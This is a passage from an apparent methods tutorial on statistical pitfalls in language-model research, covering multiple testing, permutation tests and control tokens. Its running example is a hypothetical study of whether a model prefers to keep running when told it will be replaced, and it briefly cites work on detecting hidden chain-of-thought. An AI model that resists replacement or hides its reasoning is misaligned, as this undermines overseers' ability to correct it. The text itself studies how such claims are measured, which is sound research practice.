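A model's outputs on different prompts may also be related, even when a human reader would see nothing in common between the prompts. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables of logits for many combinations of prompts and responses, and found that a small number of dimensions approximated them well in a wide range of models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated or nonsensical prompts.

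None of this forces a particular pair of tokens to move. Godey and Artzi prove that a hidden vector with just two entries is enough, in principle, for a model to give the most likely token the right probability in every context, whatever the size of the vocabulary. And if output rows pointed in random directions, an edit that moved one pair strongly would barely move most others, because two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.019 for gpt-oss.

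But tokens with similar uses tend to have similar output rows. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained a "teacher" model to favour one token, such as " seven", then trained a "student" model to imitate the teacher's probabilities, with " seven" itself left out of the training signal. The student came to favour " seven" anyway, and the other tokens that rose most were number words such as " eight", " nine" and " six". Across the vocabulary, the rank correlation between the similarity of a token's row in $W$ to the row for " seven" and the rise in that token's logit was 0.44. A single direction of change in the hidden vector accounted for about 99% of the variation in how much different tokens rose.

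Madl also tested other output rows for " seven". With a random row or the row of a dissimilar token, its logit hardly rose. This suggests that an edit spreads mostly to related tokens, so " Sure" would be more likely than " North" to move with " Yes". But Madl trained the models, whereas the researcher changed a prompt, and an added sentence may move the hidden vector in many directions at once. The experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the shifts in her study would be. The dispute over animal and number tokens centers on this coupling between tokens, which some researchers call token entanglement.

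### Why exactly zero is the wrong null

If an edit changes the hidden vector, the log-odds of a pair of tokens stay the same only when $\Delta h$ is exactly perpendicular to $w_i - w_j$. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce this, so the true average shift is very unlikely to be exactly zero for any pair, even one unrelated to the edit. A large enough study will detect a nonzero shift.

Suppose the replacement sentence raises the log-odds of " North" over " South" by an average of 0.05, enough to turn an even split into 51 to 49. Suppose also that the shift varies between scenes as much as the researcher's differences did, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With twelve scenes, the standard error of the average is 0.13, so the shift can't be distinguished from noise. With 1,000 scenes, the standard error is 0.014, which puts the shift 3.5 standard errors from zero, with a p-value below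 0.001. The result would be statistically sound, but we would learn nothing interesting from it about the model's attitude to compass directions.

A researcher can run that many prompts in an afternoon at almost no cost, so rejecting a null of exactly zero shows little more than that she ran enough of them. A more useful null is that the edit shifts " Yes" over " No" no more than it shifts comparable token pairs. If those other shifts are typically around 0.05, zero is a good enough approximation for judging her average of 0.40. If they are typically around 0.4, her result is unremarkable, even though it differs significantly from zero.

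### What a prompt edit changes

The two versions of each scene differ by only one sentence, but that sentence changes much more than whether the model faces replacement. The table lists some of the other changes and how each might raise the probability of " Yes" relative to " No". These explanations are conjectures, and some of the changes could just as well lower it.

| What the sentence changes | How it could raise " Yes" over " No" |
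|---|---|
| Length | Longer scenes may give the impression of a bigger job that still needs finishing. |
| Topic | A scene about warehouse work becomes partly a scene about AI, and stories about AI have their own stock endings. |
| Tone | Bad news may call for a determined or reassuring reply. |
| Time pressure | "Next week" is a deadline, and a deadline is a reason to keep working. |
| Role | The sentence identifies the worker as an AI model, and helpful assistants usually agree to continue. |
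| Format | An announcement now comes just before the question, where a description of the task used to be. |
| The question itself | "Carry on" can now mean "carry on until the new model arrives", which is a smaller request. |

Subtracting one version from the other removes whatever the two share, such as the warehouse and the wording of the question, but it removes nothing in this table. Averaging over scenes doesn't help either, because she added the same sentence to all twelve.

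Each of these changes contributes to $\Delta h$, the change in the hidden vector, but the score measures only how far the total moves along $w_{\text{Yes}} - w_{\text{No}}$. Many different combinations of contributions would produce the same 0.40, including some in which the replacement contributes nothing.

Vaccaro describes prompt wording as a treatment with many dimensions, since small changes to it can have large effects on the output. Smaller edits reduce the number of possible causes but seldom leave only one. For example, changing "a newer model" to "an older model" would keep the length and format the same, but replacing a model with an older one is odd, and that oddness might affect the answer.

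### How far conclusions move with the specification

Vaccaro's anchoring experiment, which the first section introduced, measured how much such choices can matter. The 2,430 specifications were all the combinations of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | A human-like persona, an incentive, or none |
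| Distance of the anchor | High, medium or low |
| Delivery of the anchor | As a comparison, embedded in the text, or incidental |
| Question | Five estimation questions |
| Outliers | Included or excluded |

Vaccaro measured anchoring with an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from below zero, which indicates the reverse effect, to above 1. Vaccaro warns that even a result that holds "across three models from different families" could have been selected from a much larger set of analyses, most of which would give a different answer.

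The range overstates how arbitrary the conclusions are. The highest and lowest of 2,430 measurements would be far apart even if they differed only by noise. Some of the choices are also part of the phenomenon, because anchoring could reasonably depend on how far away the anchor is. Only the treatment of outliers is a matter of analysis alone. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

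The experiment had no right answer, so it could show that conclusions differ but not how many are wrong. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) could count the wrong conclusions because they studied annotation, in which a model labels texts that people have already labelled. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intended or not.

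Baumann and colleagues took 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels in total. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses a social scientist might have, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and then with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it disagreed with the one based on human labels about whether there was a significant difference or about its direction.

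| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those where they showed one. The overall risk weights the two groups equally.

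Random labels missed nearly every real difference but seldom produced a false one. The models' labels produced false differences about three times as often, which suggests that their mistakes tended to fall more heavily on one of the two groups in a comparison. Collecting more labels from the same model and prompt would not remove this kind of error.

For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. Each hypothesis had at least 90 combinations, so it is not surprising that at least one usually went wrong. The 26% rate is more worrying because it applies to a researcher who tries only one reasonable combination.

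Baumann and colleagues also looked for what predicted the errors. False positives were most common, at a rate close to 70%, when the human labels had only just failed to show a significant difference. The prompt's level of detail and whether it included examples accounted for about 0.1% of the variation that the analysis could explain. Rewording a prompt could still change a model's accuracy considerably. The analysis measured only those two features of a prompt and explained just 15% of the total variation. It also treated the accuracy of the labels as a separate factor, which may have hidden some of the effect of the prompts.

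These rates concern annotation and should not be applied to the researcher's study. The models in that experiment labeled other people's texts to test hypotheses about those texts. Her hypothesis is about the model itself, and her score comes from probabilities rather than written answers. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because some of the differences they failed to show may be real. But the choices that led to wrong conclusions were ordinary and defensible, and she has to make the same kinds of choices without human labels to check them against.

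### When the variation is real behaviour

Someone defending a single specification could reply that none of this variation is an error. If a model's estimates move towards an anchor when the question draws attention to it, but not when the anchor is mentioned in passing, both results are true of the model. Human behaviour also depends on context, and psychologists treat that as a finding rather than noise.

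The reply is right about what the model does, but the researcher tried only one way of telling the model about its replacement, and her conclusion covers every reasonable way.

Statistically, wordings are another sample, in the same way as scenes. Suppose she tried $k$ wordings of the news, each in $n$ new scenes. The standard error of her average would then be

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{kn}}$$

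where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the true effect across wordings and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation across scenes. Her data put $\sigma_s$ at 0.45. If $\sigma_w$ were 0.4, her present design would have a standard error of 0.42, and her average of 0.40 would be less than one standard error from zero. Using 1,000 scenes instead of twelve would only reduce the standard error to 0.40, because the first term would stay the same. Ten wordings in twelve scenes each would reduce it to 0.13.

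The value of 0.4 for $\sigma_w$ is a guess, and she can't estimate it from one wording. The real value may be close to zero, in which case her original result would hold up well. Variation across specifications doesn't rule out general claims. If the shift were positive for nearly every reasonable wording, she could say so, even if its size varied.

People can still disagree about which wordings are reasonable. Vaccaro accepts that no single study can cover all of them, and suggests testing a defined set and generalizing only to that set. The researcher might also argue that one wording measures the preference better than the rest, so its result should count for more. That can be a good argument if her reason doesn't depend on the result. For example, she could exclude a prompt because it has low option mass, but not because the effect failed to appear.

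## How many patterns chance produces, and how to correct for them

Suppose the researcher tried several things before she settled on " Yes" over " No". She compared five different tokens with " No", in four sets of scenes, using three scoring rules. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 tests. If the replacement sentence has no systematic effect on any of these scores, each test still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. When the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ tests passes a threshold of $\alpha$ is

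$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^m$$

If 60 independent tests are run at the 0.05 level and there are no real effects, the chance that at least one passes is about 95%. On average, three will pass. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same average when explaining why it corrected its own results.

A single analysis can contain several tests that are easy to overlook. When an experiment crosses two models with three wordings and three scoring rules, the standard analysis tests three main effects and four interactions. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) points out that any design of this shape has a 30% chance of producing at least one false positive.

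Searching a vocabulary involves far more tests. Suppose she scores every token that begins with a space, which is half of the model's 100,000. If none of these 50,000 tokens has a real effect, 2,500 will pass on average. With enough scenes, a token's average shift divided by its standard error roughly follows a standard normal distribution if the token has no real effect. The largest of 100 independent draws from that distribution averages about 2.5, the largest of 1,000 about 3.2, and the largest of 50,000 about 4.2. A shift of 4.2 standard errors would have a p-value of about 0.00003 in a single test planned beforehand, but chance alone would produce a shift of about that size in the top token out of 50,000.

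### When the tests are correlated

Her 60 tests would not be independent, because the three scoring rules use the same probabilities and the five tokens share a hidden vector. Sixty null tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, produce three false positives on average, however correlated the tests are. But the correlation changes how much that number varies from one study to the next.

With 50,000 independent null tests, the number that pass has a standard deviation of about 49, so it will usually fall between 2,400 and 2,600. If all 50,000 tokens moved as one, every token would pass in 5% of studies and none would pass in the other 95%. The average would still be 2,500. For cases in between, the standard deviation is

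$$\sqrt{m\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\,r\bigr]}$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between the outcomes of two tests, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If $r$ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 49 to about 1,090.

When tests are positively correlated, their false positives tend to occur in the same studies, so more studies have none. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows this for a common task, comparing several models on the same test questions. Four models make six pairs, and six independent tests would give a 26% chance of at least one false positive. But the tests are correlated because some pairs have a model in common, such as A and B, and A and C. In 2,000 simulated studies of four equally good models on 400 shared questions, 19.2% had at least one false positive, which is still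 almost four times the 5% that a reader would assume.

Correlated tests can produce many false findings at once. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) analysed about 610,000 biological datasets, using simulated data or shuffled labels so that no real effect existed. After a standard correction for multiple tests, more than 95% of the datasets correctly showed no findings, but some of the rest showed false findings for up to 20% of all features. In data on small molecules in the body, where the correlations are stronger, the share reached about 85% of roughly 65 features.

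Kanduri and colleagues argue in the paper that, contrary to intuition, hundreds of significant results can all be false. When " Yes", " Sure" and forty other agreeable words all rise together, that could also be chance, because their output rows are similar and an accident of the twelve scenes that moved one of them would probably move the others too.

### Layers, positions, neurons and directions

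Some researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's internal activations. The number of possible tests grows faster with activations than with output tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 768 activations per token, which makes 9,216 activations at one position. About 460 of them would correlate with any arbitrary label at p < 0.05 by chance. A 20-token prompt has 184,320 activations, and more than 9,000 would meet the same threshold.

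*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its learned weights with random ones. The experiment used 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the activations distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. It took each layer's principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and correlated each one with the label. Several layers had components with p below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. The paper deliberately omits a correction and states that any standard one should remove these results.

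Correcting for chance is harder with a probe because it can choose from infinitely many directions, meaning weighted sums of the activations. With 768 weights and a constant, a linear probe can almost always separate up to 769 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. A perfect score on the 300 training sentences would therefore not be evidence of a real pattern, so researchers measure a probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. In the BERT experiment, a probe did better than guessing even on such examples. No correction for multiple tests would remove that result, but the next section describes a comparison with randomised models that addresses it.

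### Selecting and estimating on the same data

A researcher who scans 50,000 tokens will usually report the one that shifted most and by how much. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this circular analysis, also known as double dipping, because the researcher uses the same data to choose what to test and to test it.

In the running example, the standard error of her average over twelve scenes was 0.13. Suppose that none of the 50,000 tokens has a real shift, that they vary independently, and that each varies between scenes as much as her original score did. The largest average would then be about 4.2 × 0.13 = 0.55, bigger than the 0.40 that started her study. In twelve new scenes, the same token would average about zero, because it was chosen for errors that happened to be positive.

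Small samples make this worse because a false positive has to be large to reach significance. When Makin and Orban de Xivry simulated pairs of unrelated variables, the correlations that reached significance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. False correlations in small samples look large because the samples are small, but readers often take their size as evidence that they are real.

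Circularity can be harder to spot when the researcher divides her data instead of choosing a token. Suppose she sorts the scenes by their score in the plain version and finds that the replacement sentence raises the low scores and lowers the high ones. This doesn't by itself show that news of replacement pulls the model towards indecision, because the difference she is explaining is the new score minus the plain one, so the plain score is part of it. If the two versions had equally variable scores with a correlation of 0.8, and the sentence did nothing on average, the plain score would still have a correlation of −0.32 with the difference.

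Selecting a token to test doesn't inflate the false positive rate if the selection criterion is independent of the test result under the null hypothesis. The researcher could search only tokens that are common in ordinary text, or choose the token using six scenes and estimate its shift in the other six.

### Correcting a list of p-values

All corrections start from a family, the set of tests that the researcher will judge together. Some corrections limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. Others limit the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of false positives among the results reported as significant, counted as zero when there are no such results.

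The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

1. Count the tests in the family, $m$.
2. Report a result only if its p-value is at most $\alpha/m$.

Using a threshold of $\alpha/m$ for each of $m$ tests keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$, however the tests are correlated. Each test of a true null hypothesis has at most an $\alpha/m$ chance of passing, and the chance that any of them passes can't exceed the sum of those chances. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold for her 60 tests is 0.00083.

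Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and finds at least as much:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, the next with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that fails, and report only those before it.

The threshold can be less strict after the first result passes because at most $m-1$ of the nulls can be true, unless that result is a false positive.

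The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/m$.
3. Report that result and every one with a smaller p-value, even if some of those missed their own thresholds.

Mandujano Reyes's real data show the difference. Six openly available models, each with about seven billion parameters, answered the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Six models make 15 pairs to compare, and the table gives the six smallest p-values and their thresholds at $\alpha = q = 0.05$.

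| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.051 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0200 |

Without correction, five pairs of models differ significantly. Three remain significant under either the Bonferroni or the Holm correction. Mandujano Reyes did not apply Benjamini-Hochberg, but with these p-values it would keep all five. The third pair that passes the stricter corrections is borderline, because its p-value under a different, equally defensible statistical model was 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold.

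Bonferroni is most useful to a paper's readers, because they can apply it to any published p-value if they know how many tests were run. Holm is better for someone who has the full list of p-values. Both suit a small set of tests in which every positive result will become a claim, such as the comparisons in a ranking of models. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first screening, where the researcher wants a list of tokens to follow up and can accept some false leads.

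A false discovery rate is easy to misread. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies another method of controlling it to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features that are meant to be interpretable. According to the paper, researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the rate is an average over many possible datasets, so it doesn't limit the share of false positives among these 129 features. Kanduri and colleagues analysed datasets in which every finding was false by construction. The false discovery rate was still close to the intended 5% in most settings, because most datasets produced no findings.

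The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way. This assumption may not hold for tokens, because their probabilities can move in opposite directions. The guarantee for a variant, Benjamini-Yekutieli, holds under any correlation, but the variant divides $q$ by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 11.4 for 50,000 tokens. In the comparison by Kanduri and colleagues, Benjamini-Yekutieli produced large numbers of false findings less often than Benjamini-Hochberg, and fewer of them when it did, but it also missed more of the real effects.

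### The largest statistic over the whole vocabulary

A permutation test doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. The researcher repeatedly rearranges her data in ways that would make no difference if the null were true, then counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. Brain-imaging researchers, who run tens of thousands of correlated tests in every study, have used this approach for decades. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a widely used introduction.

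For paired data, rearranging means changing the signs of the differences. If the replacement sentence is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, a difference of 0.9 in the first scene could equally have been −0.9. Twelve scenes allow $2^{12}$ = 4,096 patterns of plus and minus signs. Her twelve differences add up to 4.8. In 62 of the 4,096 patterns, the total is at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 62/4,096, or 0.015. This is smaller than the 0.039 in the first section, where the test used only the signs of the differences.

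That p-value is valid if " Yes" over " No" was the only comparison she would ever have made. Suppose she compares each of the 50,000 tokens with " No". The smallest p-value any token can have is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, which occurs when all twelve of its differences have the same sign and only the real pattern and its mirror image are that extreme. The Bonferroni threshold for 50,000 tests is 0.000001, so no token could pass, however large its shift. With $n$ pairs the smallest p-value is $2/2^n$, so she would need at least 21 pairs to get below the threshold.

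She could get smaller p-values from twelve scenes with an ordinary t-test. But a p-value of 0.000001 is accurate only if the differences follow a normal distribution far into its tails, and twelve observations can't show whether they do.

The solution is to test the winner against other winners. A family contains a false positive only if its largest statistic crosses the threshold, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, so it is enough to know how large the largest statistic gets by chance. The steps are:

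1. For each of the 50,000 tokens, calculate the difference between the two versions in all twelve scenes.
2. Calculate each token's t statistic, its average difference divided by the standard error of that average.
3. Choose one of the 4,096 patterns of signs. In every scene with a minus sign, reverse the differences for all 50,000 tokens together.
4. Calculate all the t statistics again and record the largest one, ignoring its sign.
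5. Repeat this for all 4,096 patterns, including the original one.
6. The corrected p-value of a token is the share of the 4,096 recorded values that are at least as large as the token's own t statistic, again ignoring its sign.

As a formula, the corrected p-value of token $j$ is

$$p_j = \frac{\#\left\{f : \max_k |t_k^{(f)}| \ge |t_j|\right\}}{4096}$$

where $t_k^{(f)}$ is the statistic of token $k$ under pattern $f$.

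Suppose the most extreme token is " Still", with a t of 10.2, and 124 of the 4,096 patterns produce a maximum at least that large. The corrected p-value for " Still" is 124/4,096, or 0.030, so it passes even with only twelve pairs. The token " Yes" has a t of 3.08. Nearly every pattern would give at least one of the 50,000 tokens a larger t, so the corrected p-value for " Yes" would be close to 1.

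The test succeeds where Bonferroni fails because it uses the size of the t statistic. Among 50,000 tokens with no real effect, about 24 would have twelve differences of the same sign by chance. Bonferroni uses only the p-value, which is 0.0005 for all of them and for " Still", whereas using the maximum t statistic distinguishes a t of 10.2 from a t of 5.

Reversing whole scenes also preserves the correlations between tokens. If " Yes" and " Sure" rise and fall together in the real data, they do so in every rearrangement. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this test gets easier to pass when tokens are more closely correlated, because the largest value in each rearrangement tends to be lower.

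The statistic has to be comparable across tokens. If she used the plain average shift, tokens whose scores vary widely between scenes would produce nearly all the maxima, and a small but steady shift in another token would not stand out. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) recommends statistics such as t for this reason.

The whole procedure takes about 205 million t statistics, all from scores she has already stored, so she doesn't need to run the model again. With many more scenes she could not go through every pattern, but a random sample is enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the formula for that case, with $B$ random rearrangements of which $b$ are at least as extreme as the real data:

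$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

The added 1 stands for the real data, and it prevents a p-value of zero.

### What the sign-flip test assumes

The test assumes that the scenes are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, all the differences in a scene would be just as likely with their signs reversed. An average shift of zero doesn't guarantee this symmetry. For example, the sentence might lower a token's score by 0.1 in eleven-twelfths of all the scenes she could have written and raise it by 1.1 in the rest. The average shift would be exactly zero, but in 35% of samples of twelve scenes the score would fall in every scene, and the test for that one token would then give a p-value of 0.0005.

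Real data can violate the assumption without anyone noticing. *Cluster failure revisited* reports that permutation tests comparing two groups of brain scans had the intended error rate, but sign-flip tests on a single group did not. After trying numerous remedies, the researchers attributed the failure to artefacts in the scans. Anyone studying token probabilities should at least look at the differences for each token that passes the test, and be wary if a few scenes dominate or the distribution is skewed.

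Related scenes are a problem too. If her twelve scenes came from four settings with three scenes in each, Winkler and colleagues would have her reverse all the scenes from a setting together. She would effectively have only four observations, which give $2^4$ = 16 patterns and a smallest possible p-value of 0.125, so no result could be significant.

Even when its assumptions hold, the test has little power with twelve pairs. If the 50,000 tokens were independent and their differences normally distributed, a token would need a t of about 9.7 to pass. The threshold is this high because, with so few scenes, some tokens have a tiny spread by chance and therefore a very large t. A token that varied as much as " Yes" did would need an average shift of about 1.26. With 100 pairs, the required t would fall to about 5.2 and the required shift to 0.23, so a shift of 0.40 would pass easily.

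Correcting a p-value leaves the estimated effect unchanged. With 100 pairs, a token whose true shift was 0.20 would pass the corrected threshold only in samples where the estimated shift was 0.23 or more, so the estimate would be too high. Measuring the true shift would still require new scenes.

The null hypothesis is also still that the shift is exactly zero, so she would need control tokens to find out whether " Yes" shifted more than comparable tokens did.

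### What belongs in the family

Every procedure above requires the researcher to decide which tests to correct together. She could make more results significant by dividing the tests into smaller families and correcting each family separately. If she treated her 60 tests as five families of twelve, one for each token, the Bonferroni threshold would rise from 0.00083 to 0.0042. The chance of at least one false positive among the 60 tests would rise from at most 5% to as much as 23% if the families were independent.

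A sensible rule is to group the tests that would have supported the same claim. If she would have written "the model prefers to keep running" after a positive result for any of the five tokens, in any set of scenes and with any scoring rule, all 60 tests belong together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests this way, "by their claims, not by convenience". It computed a score for hidden reasoning in 16 combinations of model, dataset and software, and corrected those 16 together because its main claims depended on them. Seven were significant before Holm's correction and six after.

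The 16 included negative controls, cases where the score was expected to show no effect. After the correction, no control was significantly positive. The paper points out that this doesn't establish that the controls were zero, because a correction makes every positive result harder to obtain. A control token's failure to reach a corrected threshold therefore doesn't show that the token did not move.

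Permutation can also handle a mixed family of tests. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2016), in *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*, apply the same rearrangement to several measures at once. She could likewise reverse a scene under all three of her scoring rules together and take the largest t over every token, rule and set of scenes.

This works only for tests she can list, and much of a real search goes unlisted. A researcher working with a language model might glance at the ten tokens whose probabilities changed most, reword the question, drop a scene that looks odd and look again. She may not compute any p-values until the end. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how this happens in its own field, where researchers alternate between "preliminary" graphs and "preliminary" statistics over several months, until they can no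 longer tell which came first.

Every correction formula requires either the number of tests or the data from each one, so none can correct for tests that nobody recorded. Guessing the number afterwards doesn't help much, because the tests a researcher would have run on different data also count, as Gelman and Loken argued, and she may not know what those were. If she kept rewording the prompt until the effect appeared, there may be no meaningful number to guess, since each new wording depended on the result of the last.

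Readers can still divide 0.05 by the p-value to find the largest number of tries at which a result would pass a Bonferroni correction. For " Yes" over " No", 0.05/0.015 is 3.3, so the result passes with up to three tries. If she looked at " Sure", " Gladly" and one other wording before settling on " Yes", she made four tries, and her result is no longer significant. A published p-value of 0.000001 would pass with up to 50,000 tries.

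A reader can do this division for any paper, but can rarely find out how many tries there were. Makin and Orban de Xivry write that some forms of this flexibility are almost impossible to detect unless the researchers preregistered their plan. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as an unusual new measure or a large set of measures of which the paper reports only a few. In a study of token probabilities, an unexplained choice of token is a similar sign. If a paper reports a shift in the probability of " Still" without explaining the choice of that token, the family may well have been the whole vocabulary.

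## Choosing controls

A significant shift of 0.40 in " Yes" over " No" rules out an average shift of exactly zero, but the replacement sentence could move those tokens for many reasons besides replacement. A control is a repeat of the measurement that leaves out what the claim is about and keeps everything else as similar as possible. If the pattern is still there, the claim isn't needed to explain it. Each kind of control removes a different explanation:

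| Control | How to build it | Explanation it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Control tokens | Score unrelated tokens of similar frequency and length on the same prompts | The edit moves most tokens this much |
| Same edit without the concept | Add a sentence of the same length and form about something else | Any added announcement or deadline has this effect |
| Paraphrases | Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | The pattern depends on one wording |
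| Shuffled labels | Randomly reassign which example belongs to which group and rerun the analysis | The analysis finds patterns in any data |
| Reordered answers | Present the options in every order and average | The model favours a letter or a position |
| Randomised models | Run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights | The pattern comes from the text or the architecture, not from training |

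### Ranking " Yes" among control tokens

To find out whether 0.40 is a large shift for a pair of tokens, the researcher can compare it with 1,000 other pairs:

1. Choose 2,000 tokens that are whole words with a leading space, about as short as " Yes" and " No" and about as common in ordinary text. Leave out words such as " Sure" and " Never", which could express the same attitude.
2. Pair them at random, using each token once.
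3. For each pair, calculate the average shift in log-odds over the same twelve scenes.
4. Count the pairs that shifted by 0.40 or more in either direction. The direction doesn't matter because the order of the tokens in a random pair is arbitrary.

The empirical p-value is again $(1+b)/(1+B)$, as for random rearrangements, but $b is now the number of the $B$ control pairs that shifted at least as much. If 21 of the 1,000 pairs did, p is 22/1,001, or 0.022, and the shift in " Yes" over " No" is larger than that of nearly all arbitrary pairs.

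This p-value is valid only if, with no preference, " Yes" and " No" would be as likely as any control pair to rank near the top. That is doubtful here because the prompt asks for one of those two words. They have a combined probability of about 0.60, while most control tokens have almost none, so the log-odds of the requested answers may respond more to any change in the scene. Suppose she instead uses 100 pairs of words that often open a reply, such as " Well" and " First", and 17 of them shift by 0.40 or more. The p-value is then 18/101, or about 0.18, so the same shift is not unusual compared with these controls.

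She could also keep the same answer tokens but ask a different question after each scene, such as "Is this scene set indoors? Answer Yes or No." If the replacement sentence raises " Yes" by 0.35 for this question too, it probably makes the model more likely to answer yes in general.

A high rank doesn't show that the effect would appear in new scenes, because every pair was tested on the same twelve. One odd scene could push " Yes" to the top, so she still needs the sign-flip test. A high rank also doesn't identify the cause, since a deadline could move " Yes" more than almost any other pair. And the ranking is valid only if she chose " Yes" and " No" beforehand. If she had searched all 1,001 pairs for the biggest shift, the top pair would have had a p-value of 1/1,001 whatever the data. A low rank doesn't rule out a preference, because a real preference could cause a shift no larger than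 those of arbitrary pairs, which move for other reasons.

### The same edit without the concept

The replacement sentence also changed the length, topic, tone and deadline of each scene. Control sentences can separate some of these. In this invented example, each sentence comes with its average effect on " Yes" over " No":

| Added sentence | What it shares with the original | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
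| "A newer model will replace this one next week." | (the original) | 0.40 |
| "A newer forklift will replace the old one next week." | Length, format, deadline | 0.12 |
| "A newer model will work alongside this one next week." | Length, format, deadline, AI topic, the model's role | 0.33 |

With these numbers, the forklift sentence accounts for little of the effect. The "alongside" sentence reproduces most of it without any replacement, so only 0.07 could be due to replacement.

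She should test the 0.07 difference directly by subtracting one sentence's score from the other's in each scene. She shouldn't report instead that the original sentence had a significant effect and the "alongside" sentence did not, because two nearly equal effects can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. Tone could still explain the difference, since being replaced is bad news and getting a colleague may be good news.

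### Paraphrases and harmless changes

If the effect comes from replacement, it should appear however the replacement is announced. Changes that shouldn't matter also show how much a score moves when nothing of interest has changed.

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) used this kind of comparison for survey questions. It measured how much models' answers changed when the options were reordered and after three kinds of misspelling. In one version of Llama 2, the average order effect was 45.8, against about 12 for each kind of misspelling. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the order effect was only 2.7 and not significant, while swapping letters changed answers by 8.0 and scrambling the middles of words changed them by 16.0. An order effect of 8 in that model would therefore have been hard to interpret, even with a small p-value.

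### Reordered answers in surveys of models

Researchers often give models opinion surveys and compare the answers with those of human groups. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) examined the usual method on 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. For each question, they took the first-token probabilities of the option letters and rescaled them to add up to one.

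They measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the $k$ options with normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same probability. With the options in their original order, entropy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. This trend alone does not show that larger models capture more of the variety in a population.

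But the entropy hardly depended on the question. Americans split almost evenly between male and female, while most answer "no" when asked if they have given birth in the past year, yet the models' answers to the two questions were about equally spread out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected a bias towards particular letters. They measured it as the average probability of "A" over different orders of the options, minus the $1/k$ that an unbiased model would give it with $k$ options. Every model had a substantial bias, especially those with a few billion parameters or fewer. Reversing "male" and "female" could change which sex GPT-2 seemed to over-represent.

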